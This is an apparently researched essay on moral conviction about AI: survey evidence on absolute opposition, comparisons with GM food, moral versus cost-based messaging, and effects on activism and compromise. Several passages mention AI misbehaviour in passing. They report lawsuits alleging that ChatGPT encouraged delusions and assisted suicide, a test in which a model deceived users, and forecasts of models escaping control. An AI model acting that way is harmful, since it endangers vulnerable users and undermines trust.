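Some conditions may also amount to refusals because the respondent thinks AI could never meet them. For example, a father might write that an AI teacher would be fine if it could love the children. A researcher could record this as a concern about what the system can do, although the father may believe that no machine could ever love a child. The true share of absolute opponents probably lies between the results of the two methods.

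### Machines that kill

Weapons are a useful test because people who have never thought about AI art may still believe that a machine should not decide to kill. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They measured principled opposition with three statements, one of which was that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Participants also rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from satellite image analysis to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

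People with stronger principled opposition were about as favorable as anyone else toward the six uses overall, with a standardized association of -0.02, where zero means no relationship. For the autonomous lethal system alone, the association was -0.17, though this came from a follow-up analysis that the researchers hadn't preregistered. Believing that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor, at 0.63 for the six uses and 0.74 for the lethal system. People therefore applied their moral objection to the lethal system and judged the other uses largely by what they thought of AI in general.

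Even for that one use, many people did not apply the principle strictly. Germans agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions, averaging 6.17 out of 7, but their average rating of the autonomous system was 4.15, slightly on the accepting side of the midpoint. Britain's average rating of the system, 3.89, was the only one below the midpoint.

Respondents may have pictured a battery that shoots down missiles, since the question described a defense system and "units" instead of people. Or people may readily endorse a principle in the abstract but hold to it less firmly in a concrete case, especially when the machine is on their side. Either way, a researcher who had asked only about the principle would have overestimated how many people reject the weapon.

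Jungherr and colleagues did not measure opposition that depends on results. They cite earlier work by Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, who found that some people oppose autonomous weapons out of moral conviction and others because of how they expect the weapons to perform.

### A general attitude with narrow limits

Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues found a general moral attitude toward AI, whereas Friis and Riley found moral limits around a small group of jobs. Both findings can be right if each person has a single score for how readily they moralize AI, and they call a use wrong when their score exceeds that use's threshold. The threshold might be low for AI companions and very high for spam filters. A single factor would then explain everyone's answers, even though most people would object to only a few uses, and many to none.

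The studies also count different things. Friis and Riley counted an occupation as acceptable to automate if the public on the whole supported automating it. Accountants could have met that standard even if five of the 25 people who rated them were absolute opponents. Results for occupations can therefore hide a committed minority, which is the group that Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues set out to find.

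The results also depend on which uses the survey covered. AI art, AI companions and legal AI resemble the occupations Friis and Riley found most sensitive, including artists, therapists and administrative law judges. A survey about filing or operating switchboards would surely have found fewer absolute opponents.

The studies differ on how far opponents would respond to better results. Friis and Riley found that support rose when they changed the assumptions they gave people, a method that seems more reliable than asking people to predict their own reactions. But their participants answered nearly the same question twice and could easily guess which answer the researchers expected to change. By contrast, in the grading task, people with high moralization scores avoided AI even when it would have helped them.

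Probably between a fifth and a third of Americans would say they absolutely oppose the least popular uses of AI, and no more than about 6% would say so of every use. Fewer would probably stick to that answer after seeing large benefits. Mun and colleagues found few people who ruled out changing their minds, and many Germans endorsed an absolute rule about weapons without rejecting the weapon itself.

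### Using AI and building it

These estimates all concern uses of AI. None of the studies measured moral conviction about building frontier AI, which many safety rules would restrict. Mun and colleagues asked whether someone should develop each system, but every system was a product for a particular job, such as suggesting healthier meals.

Two items in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues come closer, because they concern how organizations treat their AI systems. Participants gave an average rating of 1.61 out of 7 to an organization that forces an AI system to work beyond its safety parameters, almost as low as the rating for letting AI launch nuclear weapons. They gave 1.50 to a company that feeds a system false training data to bias its results. People evidently condemn reckless or deceitful developers. But 93% of those who rated the safety item called the practice risky, so they may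 have been condemning the danger. The item also didn't cover developers who stay within the limits.

The objections to particular uses of AI don't easily extend to building a model. People want a human being to comfort them, raise their children and lead their prayers. Training a model in a data center replaces none of those people, so Daniel could oppose AI therapists absolutely without having a view on training. The single-factor result suggests that someone who moralizes AI art is more likely to moralize frontier AI than someone who doesn't, but it doesn't show how many people would.

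People could also have moral objections to frontier AI that questions about art or therapy would not reveal. One person may think it wrong for a company to expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe without their consent. Like Ruth, she would drop her opposition if independent testers showed that the risk was negligible. Her neighbor may think it wrong to create anything more intelligent than a human being, however safe it is. Both might support a pause today, but only the first would agree to end it because of the test results.

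We can't infer moral opposition to AI from fear of it. Jungherr and colleagues asked participants about several dangers of AI, including loss of control and an existential threat to humanity from unchecked development. Participants who saw more danger were slightly more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. One explanation the researchers offer is that people want their own country to have a dangerous technology if its rivals will have it anyway. Voters might likewise fear frontier AI but still want their own country to build it first.

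## How firm is moral opposition, and what hardens or softens it?

People who say that nothing would change their minds about a use of AI may be mistaken, in which case a poll that counts them as immovable exaggerates the resistance. But if they are right, safety tests and clinical trials can't win them over, and only a ban would satisfy them. Psychologists have argued for a decade about whether opponents of GM food are as immovable as they say, using much the same questions that researchers later asked about AI.

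### Do absolute opponents mean it?

In the American food survey, 64% of people opposed genetic engineering, and 71% of those opponents did so absolutely. Scott and colleagues concluded that the absolute opponents "profess to be evidence insensitive".

In *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence*, dhicks (2016) objected that a study can't conclude that people ignore evidence without testing how they respond to it. The main survey asked people to suppose that the benefits were great, but didn't show them evidence that they were.

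Scott and colleagues had run one small test of this kind, with 355 online workers. Some rated ten arguments for GM food before answering the questions about absolute opposition, and the rest rated them afterward. Two of the arguments were that GM crops could prevent blindness caused by vitamin A deficiency and help end world hunger. Of the people who had not yet read the arguments, 35% were absolute opponents, compared with 29% of those who had. The researchers concluded that the arguments made no reliable difference. But in a sample this small, a six-point gap is compatible with no effect or with a drop of about 15 points, so the test can't show whether the arguments reduced absolute opposition.

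The researchers doubted that absolute opponents were fully committed. Many packaged foods in the United States contain GM corn or soybeans, so many opponents probably eat them regularly, perhaps without knowing it.

Some people may also misunderstand the question. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies of people who agreed that the law should prohibit GM food whatever its value or risk. Most of them either did not understand the statement or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer validly, absolute opposition fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it.

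This is strong evidence that few people hold a considered view that a harmless and valuable crop should be illegal. But the others may still be hard to persuade. Suppose a man can't picture a safe GM tomato. It makes sense not to count him as a true absolutist, because he has never considered the case the question describes. But he still votes, and if no real trial could convince him that the tomato is safe, a legislator will find him as hard to satisfy as someone who rejects safe tomatoes on principle.

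Yoel Inbar, one of the three researchers behind the American food survey, later surveyed 3,025 Germans with Waldhof for *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops* (Inbar and Waldhof 2022). A large majority of people who opposed the crops, and a substantial minority of those who supported them, said that risks and benefits were irrelevant to their views. But when asked further questions, these people often gave answers that didn't fit banning or allowing the crops unconditionally. Inbar and Waldhof therefore take a middle position and recommend reading claims that risks and benefits are irrelevant as expressions of a strong moral belief, not as literal policy.

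Another German survey supports this reading. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, gave 636 people three absolute statements about GM crops. Opponents saw statements against the crops, while supporters saw the reverse, for example that the law should allow the crops however great the risks and small the benefits. On average, opponents accepted 2.29 of the three statements, compared with 1.42 for supporters. Even the mildest opponents, who only tended to oppose the crops, accepted an average of 1.97.

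People who lean only slightly against GM crops probably wouldn't ban one that was harmless and could end a famine. They are more likely using the statement to express disapproval. Two-thirds of the opponents also thought it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one worker instead of five. Most of them therefore weigh consequences when a dilemma makes the numbers clear.

Some absolute answers may also reflect haste, since many people rush through online surveys. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Moral absolutism explains support for bans better than conservative or liberal ideology*, people who answered under time pressure agreed more with absolute moral statements than people with no time limit. However, the statements concerned morality in general, and absolute answers do have some connection to support for policies. *Moral absolutism drives support for bans*, which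 reports nine studies, found that moral absolutists were more likely to support banning practices they considered immoral.

### Harm, disgust and worry

If opposition to a technology rests on disgust, evidence about safety may not address it. Scott and colleagues suspected that opposition to GM food rested on disgust. They asked people to imagine scenarios such as a woman eating tomatoes that scientists had modified to stay fresh longer, and to rate their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Disgust still distinguished absolute opponents from other opponents after the researchers controlled for anger, but anger did not after they controlled for disgust.

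In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein reanalyzed the same data and reached a very different conclusion. They calculated that perceived risk explained 24% of the variation in people's support for legal restrictions on GM food, while disgust explained 1%. Among absolute opponents, they calculated that perceived risk explained more than 30 times as much of the variation as disgust did. Perceived risk also predicted support for restrictions somewhat better among absolute opponents than among other opponents, the opposite of what we would expect if absolute opponents didn't care about harm.

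Gray and Schein also compared the food survey to asking people whether child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, and hardly anyone could imagine what the benefits might be. By the food survey's standard, these people would count as indifferent to harm, although they would say yes entirely because child prostitution harms children.

The three researchers replied that Gray and Schein had misunderstood what they meant by absolute opposition. A person can refuse every trade-off precisely because she thinks a practice is terribly harmful, so the example of child prostitution fits their account. People who think GM food is dangerous also tend to find it disgusting, and the researchers objected that Gray and Schein's method credited almost all of this overlap to risk. When the overlap is divided between the two, risk accounts for 30% of the differences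 and disgust for 8%.

On either calculation, perceived risk predicts how much regulation a person wants better than disgust does, but disgust better predicts whether an opponent will call her opposition absolute. In the researchers' own reanalysis, disgust had 2.7 times the weight of risk in predicting absolute opposition. As with the AI surveys, neither side's data show whether the moral objection or the belief in danger came first.

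There is also some doubt that the feeling was disgust. In *Measurement is the core disgust problem* (2018), Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues asked 922 people the same question about prohibition and found that 74% of opponents were absolute. They then randomly assigned people to report their feelings about GM food in one of three ways. Of the absolute opponents who had to choose between "angry" and "disgusted", 73% chose "disgusted". Of those who could choose from twelve feelings, only 7% chose "grossed out", while 27% chose "suspicious" and 22% "worried". Of those who wrote down whatever was going through their minds, about 4% used a word for disgust, and 60% wrote only about harm and risk.

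Disgust therefore seems to have stood out in the earlier research partly because people had so few alternatives to choose from. This result weakens the theory that disgust drives absolute opposition. The share of opponents who gave absolute answers was about as high as before, but the result suggests that many of them are worried, and a worried person has more reason than a disgusted one to listen to evidence about safety.

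### What carries over to AI

The same doubts apply to the AI surveys. Between a fifth and a third of Americans say they absolutely oppose the least popular uses of AI, but many of them probably mean that they strongly disapprove, and would accept those uses under some conditions. The German research suggests that even a person who mildly dislikes AI therapists might agree that the law should prohibit them whatever their benefits. Researchers could check this by asking follow-up questions about particular cases, as Inbar and Waldhof did. One question could be about a chatbot that counsels people in a remote town with no therapist.

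There is also reason to take people's answers about AI more seriously than their answers about GM food. In the grading task described earlier, people who moralized AI gave up help they could have used, whereas many opponents of GM food eat it. The comparison is not quite fair, since a chatbot is easier to avoid than an ingredient in a packaged meal. Still, the grading task shows that at least some people who give absolute answers about AI act on them.

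Expert opinion also differs between GM food and AI. Scott and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of members of a large American scientific society thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. A worried opponent of GM food therefore disagrees with most scientists. Researchers who study frontier AI have no such consensus that it is safe, and some share the public's worry. Someone who can't imagine a safe version of frontier AI may still have understood the question. To reassure that person, developers would need evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

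Disgust may matter less for most uses of AI than for food, which people put in their bodies. When Scott and colleagues asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, anger, but not disgust, distinguished absolute opponents from other opponents. A person who learns that software has rejected her job application seems more likely to feel angry than disgusted. A romantic chatbot might provoke either reaction.

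### Arguments that change minds

More recent surveys have found even more absolute opposition to GM food, especially in Europe. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 1,599 people in the United States, Germany and France. The researchers had presented the breakdown by country at a conference, in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019).

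| Country | Not opposed | Opposed, not absolutely | Absolutely opposed | Share of opponents who are absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |

People who give this answer are more committed than other opponents, even if few would hold to it in every imaginable case. Inbar and colleagues found that absolute opponents considered the issue more important to them personally, were less willing to eat the food, supported restrictions more strongly and were more willing to take part in activism.

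The conference talk also reported a test of four arguments on absolute opponents. A moral counter-argument was the most effective, changing the minds of 31%. Arguments about safety, naturalness and "playing God" each persuaded between 9% and 18%. Some people would probably answer differently the second time even without hearing an argument, so the weakest argument may have persuaded hardly anyone.

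One moral counter-argument, for example, is that it is wrong to withhold a crop that would save poor children from blindness. This answers the moral objection with another moral claim, whereas an argument about safety doesn't address the moral objection. No clinical trial of AI therapists would sway Daniel, but he might hesitate if someone told him that a suicidal teenager in his town had been on a waiting list for six months, and asked whether it was right to leave her with nobody to talk to.

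That argument appeals to a benefit as well as a duty. If it moved Daniel, his opposition would be less absolute than he thought. But more than two-thirds of absolute opponents kept their position after the moral counter-argument. In the earlier test with online workers, absolute opponents also rated arguments about benefits to the world's poor below the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale, although participants overall found such arguments among the most persuasive.

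### Moral and nonmoral messages

A moral argument can change a person's position and make them hold the new one more firmly. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three experiments with American adults recruited online. The researchers wrote messages against crime-surveillance systems and hiring algorithms, both of which resemble current uses of AI.

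In the first experiment, 2,151 people read a neutral description of a crime-surveillance technology. They rated how much they supported it and how much their position reflected their core moral beliefs. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group read a moral message about harm and misuse, another read a moral message about intrusion and lost freedom, and a third read a nonmoral message about high cost and inefficiency. The control group reread the neutral description. Everyone then repeated their ratings.

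The second experiment applied the same design to hiring algorithms, with 1,590 people and a single moral message about harm and unfairness. The third had 1,015 people, who read about hiring algorithms and gave their ratings in one sitting. The table shows how much each message changed answers relative to the control group, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is small, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to a position above about 58% of it.

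| Effect of the message | Surveillance (2,151 people) | Hiring (1,590 people) | Hiring (1,015 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral message on support | -0.44 (harm), -0.42 (liberty) | -0.44 | -0.78 |
| Nonmoral message on support | -0.43 | -0.46 | -0.67 |
| Moral message on moral conviction | +0.24 (harm), +0.16 (liberty) | +0.22 | +0.55 |
| Nonmoral message on moral conviction | -0.10 | -0.15 | -0.20 |

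The moral and nonmoral messages reduced support by similar amounts, but the moral messages strengthened people's moral conviction, while the nonmoral messages weakened it. The weakening effect was the smaller of the two, and in the first experiment it could have been due to chance. The researchers had designed that experiment mainly to test whether people respond best to messages that match their values, and found no evidence that they do. But they then predicted the effects on moral conviction in advance for the other two experiments and found them both times, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

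Attitudes remained strong even when they became less moralized. In the third experiment, the nonmoral message lowered people's moral conviction but made their positions more extreme and made them more certain of those positions. They resembled the translator who is sure she opposes AI translation but regards the competition as bad luck.

The third experiment also measured willingness to compromise. Participants first considered two candidates for mayor who both agreed with them about the hiring algorithm. One would reject any proposal that departed from that position, while the other would make concessions in exchange for gains elsewhere. People who had read the moral message supported the uncompromising candidate more than the control group did, by 0.22 standard deviations, and more than people who had read the nonmoral message, by 0.16. The messages did not reliably change support for the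 candidate who would compromise.

A similar question about two managers gave mixed results. Readers of the moral message were slightly more willing than the control group to work with an uncompromising manager. They were less willing (by 0.25) than readers of the nonmoral message to work with a compromising manager.

Finally, participants played a game for real money. Each chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and was told that their partner held the opposite view. The pair made a deal only if both chose the same policy, and that policy determined how they split the payoff. Participants who had read the moral message conceded 0.16 less to their partner than the control group did.

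On most measures, then, moral messages made people slightly less willing to compromise. The evidence that nonmoral messages make people more willing is much weaker. In the game, and in the questions about the compromising candidate and manager, people who had read the nonmoral message were no more willing to compromise than people who had read a neutral description. An advocate who argues from cost may avoid making her audience less willing to compromise, but these results don't suggest that she will make it more willing.

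All the messages were against a technology, and participants answered right after reading them, so the experiments can't show whether a moral message in favor of a safety rule would work the same way, or how long the effects last. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also point out that people may think about these technologies less often than about heavily politicized issues such as abortion. The effects might be different if AI became that divisive.

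Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which practical arguments persuaded people only if they had not already moralized the issue. Arguments about cost may therefore work best on people who don't yet see the issue as a moral one. They also cite a study that used much shorter messages and found no difference in moralization, so a single headline about AI may have very little effect, even if it uses strongly moral language.

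An advocate for safety rules often has to choose between a moral argument, such as that companies have no right to gamble with people's lives without asking them, and a practical one, such as that testing a model costs far less than cleaning up after a disaster. If the experiments are a guide, both arguments could win about the same number of supporters, but people who heard the moral one would be less willing to compromise.

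### How an attitude becomes moral

Psychologists divide moralization into two steps, recognition and amplification. In recognition, someone begins to see an issue as a moral one. In amplification, a faint moral attitude grows stronger. Kodapanakkal and colleagues note that research has linked moralization to perceiving harm, feeling a strong emotion, and connecting the issue to a broader moral principle.

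Suppose a mother regards her son's homework chatbot as a convenience. Recognition occurs when she learns that a similar chatbot advised another boy to hide his distress from his parents, and she wonders for the first time whether it is right to sell such products to children. Amplification follows months later, when she reads that the company had ignored its own staff's warnings, becomes angry, and is now convinced that selling them to children is wrong.

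The hiring experiments give some evidence that emotion plays a role. Moral messages made people angrier and more disgusted than the neutral description did, but nonmoral messages did not. People who felt more disgust also had more moral conviction in both experiments, as did people who felt more anger in one of them. These findings were exploratory, and the researchers didn't manipulate the emotions separately, so growing conviction could equally have caused the anger.

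Both kinds of message made people think the algorithm was riskier, but only the moral message increased their moral conviction. Fear was unrelated to moral conviction. In the studies of meat eating described earlier, however, a stronger recognition of harm accompanied moralization. This may be because those participants learned that people made particular animals suffer, while a general sense that an algorithm is risky involves no victim or culprit.

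If so, warnings of an AI catastrophe may frighten people without turning their opposition into a moral conviction. A forecast that a future model could escape human control involves no one who has already been hurt, whereas an account of a child whom a chatbot has harmed gives readers a victim and a company to blame. No experiment has compared the two kinds of message, but if they do differ in this way, moral conviction might grow fastest around harms that safety rules don't address.

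Researchers have studied demoralization less than moralization. In the third experiment, the nonmoral message made people think more about how much the algorithm would cost, and those who thought more about cost had less moral conviction. A debate about money may lead people to treat an issue as something to bargain over.

### Popes, lawsuits and electricity bills

Religious leaders can lead their followers to see AI as a moral issue by connecting it to principles they already hold. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He issued *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (2026). A Catholic who had thought of AI as office software now has a reason to connect it with her church's teaching on human dignity.

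A person could take the Pope's moral language about AI to heart and want AI regulated rather than banned, because he calls for human oversight, not abolition. In October 2026, he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, as Catholic World News reports in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

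Not everyone who follows the Pope on AI will have a moral conviction about it. A parishioner who objects to autonomous weapons only because the Church does has what Skitka and her colleagues call a conventional attitude, and would change her mind if the Church changed its teaching. Another may come to believe that a machine should never decide to kill, and would still believe it whatever a later pope said. To measure the encyclical's effect, researchers would need to ask the same Catholics about their moral convictions before and after they heard of it.

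Reports of harm to children are easier to amplify. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), that it encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

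A parent who reads about these cases may become very angry and firmly convinced that the company did wrong. But like Ruth, she objects to the harm. A law that kept children away from dangerous chatbots might satisfy her, as might proof that the new protections work. Her conviction could also outlast the harm, or spread from one company to AI in general. This is plausible because people who moralize one use of AI tend to moralize others, but researchers would have to follow the same people over time to confirm it.

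Disputes over data centers may have the opposite effect, since opponents often talk about electricity bills and water. These arguments resemble the nonmoral messages in the experiments, which increased opposition but reduced moral conviction. An illustrator who first objected to image generators as theft might hear so much about her power bill that she comes to see AI mainly as an expense. She would still oppose AI, but a utility company could partly win her over with a lower rate. Each participant in the experiments read only one message, whereas a voter may hear a sermon, read about a lawsuit and open an electricity bill in the same week.

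## What does moral conviction do to political behavior?

Moral conviction is associated with more political effort, less willingness to compromise and less deference to authority. Most of the evidence comes from issues other than AI, such as abortion, climate change and pensions, because few researchers have studied what people with moral convictions about AI do in politics. Most of it is also correlational, because researchers can measure people's convictions but can't easily assign them. Voters who see AI as a question of right and wrong may campaign, reject any deal with AI companies, or do nothing.

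### Voting, volunteering and protest

Skitka and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 21 data sets with 39,085 cases across 40 issues. It found that people with stronger moral conviction about a cause or candidate voted more and took part in more activism, and that the link was equally strong on the left and the right. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of research on protest, cites a meta-analysis by Agostini and van Zomeren of 36 studies with 24,708 people. They found a correlation of 0.36 between taking part in protests and either moral conviction or a sense of obligation.

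A correlation of that size is substantial but leaves many exceptions. If we split people into two halves by strength of conviction, about 62% of the more convinced half would protest more than the typical person, compared with about 38% of the less convinced half.

A sense of duty seems to explain much of the link between moral conviction and plans to act. In three studies of campus disputes, including a graduate assistants' strike and a faculty union drive, feeling obliged to act helped explain why people with stronger convictions were more likely to plan to take part, while believing that action would make a difference did not. If AI is similar, moral conviction could mobilize even people like the Minnesota truck driver who feels he has no way to control the technology.

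People with strong moral convictions about an issue are also more likely to do unpaid work for it. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger convictions about the crisis were more likely to demonstrate, contact officials, collect donations, and help in camps and shelters. Skitka and colleagues give the example of Greta Thunberg, who began a solitary school strike outside the Swedish parliament in 2018 because she saw acting on climate change as her moral responsibility. By March 2019, an estimated 1.6 million students in 124 countries had walked out of school in one day. Most had little to gain personally from the policies they wanted. AI safety rules need supporters who will act without pay or personal gain, because the people a rule would save from a future catastrophe don't know who they are and can't hire lobbyists.

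It is less clear that conviction causes the effort. Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action*, surveyed 1,427 Australians who supported action on climate change and invited them back twice over the following year. People whose moral conviction was one standard deviation higher scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on intention to take part in lawful activism, after controls for anger, political ideology, personality and other factors. But over time, a rise in conviction did not predict a later rise in activism intentions. Instead, people who became more willing to act tended to become more morally convinced afterward.

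Someone might attend a meeting about AI because a friend invited her, and form a moral conviction there. That conviction would still help a campaign keep her as a volunteer, but counting people with moral convictions would be a poor way to predict who will turn up in the first place.

An experiment gives better evidence that moral arguments can lead people to take political action. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments for climate action recorded civic and political actions at a 34% higher rate than a control group. They were active on only slightly more days (18 of 56, compared with 16). Many of the actions were small, such as looking up information or talking to a friend, though some people joined a campaign group.

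### Compromise

*No Compromise* (Ryan, 2014) reports four studies of whether people with moral convictions resist political bargains. In a national survey, 1,045 Americans said whether they preferred a representative who "compromises to get things done" or one who sticks to principles no matter what. People who saw many political issues in moral terms were less likely to choose the compromiser. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, moving from the lowest to the highest tendency to moralize would reduce the chance of choosing the compromiser by about 17 percentage points.

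People often like compromise in principle but dislike actual compromises, so Ryan also asked 214 students and 413 online workers about specific deals on five issues. One deal would have closed a shortfall in Social Security, the American public pension program, by raising taxes and cutting benefits. Going from the lowest to the highest moral conviction reduced approval of a deal by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Ryan compared each person's answers across issues, so the result can't just reflect some people being stubborn about everything.

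Politicians who compromise can lose the support of people who agree with them. A nationally representative sample of 1,306 people considered two imaginary candidates for Congress. Both candidates shared the respondent's view of Social Security, but only one was willing to negotiate on part of it. People with the strongest moral conviction leaned about a tenth of the full scale further toward the candidate who would not negotiate than people with the weakest did.

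Ryan then offered people in the same sample up to $4, on the condition that an organization on the other side of the Social Security debate would also get money. The most common choice was to take nothing. 65% of people refused all the money when the organization was Tea Party Patriots, a conservative group, and 44% did when it was a progressive group. People with stronger moral conviction refused more often, but this result was borderline and could be due to chance. A few dollars is a small sacrifice, so the study doesn't show that people would give up a tax cut or a medical treatment to deny their opponents a gain.

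Having a personal stake in an issue made no reliable difference to people's willingness to compromise in any of the three studies that measured it. So a translator who could lose half her income to AI may be more open to a bargain, such as payment for the use of her past work, than someone who thinks it wrong to send a condolence letter written by a chatbot. Holding an extreme position, by contrast, reduced willingness to compromise at least as much as moral conviction did.

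Ryan measured people's convictions rather than manipulating them, so something else about these people might explain their reluctance to bargain. The message experiments described earlier make a causal effect more plausible, since moral messages slightly lowered willingness to compromise. The effects are modest in both kinds of study. A politician who strikes a deal would lose some enthusiasm among supporters with strong convictions but would probably keep most of their votes.

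Refusing to compromise can also protect something valuable. Ryan notes that "compromise" can mean progress or selling out. Voters who punish any concession make it harder for politicians to reach sensible agreements, but also to trade away protections for campaign donations.

### Fair procedures and wrong outcomes

People usually accept decisions they dislike more readily if they think the authority reached them fairly. This helps a court or agency govern people who disagree with each other. But moral conviction seems to weaken the effect, as psychologists found when the US Supreme Court ruled on physician-assisted suicide.

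Oregon allows doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who ask for them. The US attorney general tried to use federal drug law to stop the practice, and in 2006 the Supreme Court sided with Oregon. Researchers surveyed the same Americans before and after the ruling, so they could measure any change in people's views of the Court.

According to Skitka and colleagues, people's moral conviction about assisted suicide predicted their willingness to accept the Court's ruling better than whether they had considered the Court fair and legitimate. Opponents with strong convictions saw the ruling as unfair and not binding, whatever they had thought of the Court beforehand, while supporters with strong convictions saw it as fair.

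The ruling also changed how people saw the Court. *Moral and religious convictions* reports that people with stronger moral convictions in favor of assisted suicide came to see the Court as more legitimate, and people morally opposed came to see it as less legitimate. A moral conviction can therefore strengthen or weaken an institution's standing, depending on who wins. Researchers later found the same pattern after the Court struck down bans on same-sex marriage.

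Religious faith doesn't explain this. Before the assisted-suicide ruling, people with stronger moral convictions on the issue trusted the Court less to decide it correctly, while people with stronger religious convictions trusted it more. The two kinds of conviction correlated at only 0.32, so they shared about a tenth of their variance.

Experiments have tested the role of procedure more directly. In one, a group decided how to divide a donation to a charity whose aims either matched or conflicted with each participant's position on abortion. Some participants had a say in the division and others did not, and all of them thought it was fairer to have a say. But people with strong moral convictions about abortion judged whether the choice of charity was fair only by which side the charity was on, whether or not they had a say.

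Another experiment measured behavior. People read about a legal decision and filled in a questionnaire with a pen they were supposed to return. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions. The result suggests that a ruling people find immoral can weaken their respect for rules in general, though stealing a pen is much less serious than defying a court.

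Fair procedures still have some influence. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended the claim that moral convictions often override them, but conceded that people's earlier views of a procedure's fairness sometimes predict their later views, even when they have a moral stake in the outcome. People may also obey a ruling they consider unfair. Most Americans who reject a Supreme Court decision still obey it, and campaign to change the law or the judges.

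Suppose Congress created an agency to license frontier AI, and the agency approved a powerful new model after public hearings and months of independent testing. Someone who thought it wrong to build such a model at all would probably judge the approval unfair and trust the agency less. If the agency refused the license, someone convinced that it is wrong to delay cures for disease might react the same way.

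### Experts, majorities and bad orders

People with moral convictions also give less weight to what most others think. People often go along with a majority they privately disagree with, because they fear ridicule or doubt their own judgment. Several experiments found that people resist this pressure more when they have a moral conviction on the issue, even if they must dissent in public. In one experiment, this held after controlling for other measures of attitude strength.

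People with strong moral convictions can similarly resist evidence from experts. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) describes seven online experiments in France in which 3,570 people evaluated reports of research on hiring discrimination in universities. People who were more morally committed to gender equality found research that reported discrimination more convincing, and their prior beliefs didn't fully explain this. They were also more likely to conclude that women faced discrimination when the evidence pointed the other way.

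A strong conviction about AI could lead people on either side to dismiss evidence against their view. Daniel might dismiss a good trial of AI therapists as the work of the industry, while an engineer who thinks it immoral to slow medical progress might dismiss a test in which a model deceived its users.

Not all experts and authorities deserve deference, however. An employee who sees safety as a matter of right and wrong may be more willing to object when a manager tells her to leave a bad result out of a report, even if all her colleagues keep quiet. Decety and colleagues focus on the harm that moral convictions do, but they acknowledge that these convictions can also give people the courage to stand up to injustice even when they suffer for it.

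Psychology offers less direct evidence on this than one might expect. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, many people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Milgram concluded that few people can resist an authority that tells them to act immorally. Skitka and colleagues object that he never asked whether participants saw their situation in moral terms. Some may have seen it as following a scientist's procedure, in which case their obedience doesn't show that moral conviction gives way under orders.

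### Hostility toward opponents

People who see their position as an objective moral truth are likely to think less of those who reject it. In surveys in the United States and China, people with stronger moral convictions on an issue wanted more distance from those who disagreed. In laboratory studies, people also sat farther from a stranger they believed held the opposite view.

There is some evidence that moral conviction can come before hostility. In a study that followed American voters through a presidential campaign, those with stronger moral convictions about the candidates early on later felt more hostility toward the candidate they opposed. Moral language also tends to attract hostility on social media. Decety and colleagues describe an analysis of 691,234 posts by politicians, journalists and activists, along with about 35 million replies, which found that posts with more moral words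 were more likely to receive hate speech in reply. But moral language is also common in posts about subjects that already divide people, which could explain part of the link.

Moral conviction doesn't always lead to hostility. In one study, the link between conviction and intolerance was weaker when people were in a mindful state and stronger when they were mentally overloaded. A public meeting that gives people time to listen might therefore produce less hostility than an online exchange.

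### Violence for a cause

Some people judge violence largely by whether it serves their side. In one experiment, participants learned that a defendant had been killed, either by a vigilante before his trial or by the state after a fair one. People who were certain of his guilt thought his death equally fair in both cases, and people who were certain of his innocence thought it equally unfair. The trial mattered only to those who were unsure of his guilt.

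Decety and colleagues describe a study in which college students looked at photographs of violent protests during a brain scan. Students with stronger moral convictions about a cause rated violence on its behalf as more appropriate. However, calling violence in a photograph appropriate is very different from committing it, and college students are a narrow sample.

The Australian climate survey gives a better idea of how many people would consider breaking the law. Hornsey and colleagues asked about support for "radical" action, which ranged from violence to donating to an organization that sometimes breaks the law. Only 56 of the 1,427 supporters of climate action (3.9%) scored above the midpoint of the scale, and 46% strongly disagreed with every item.

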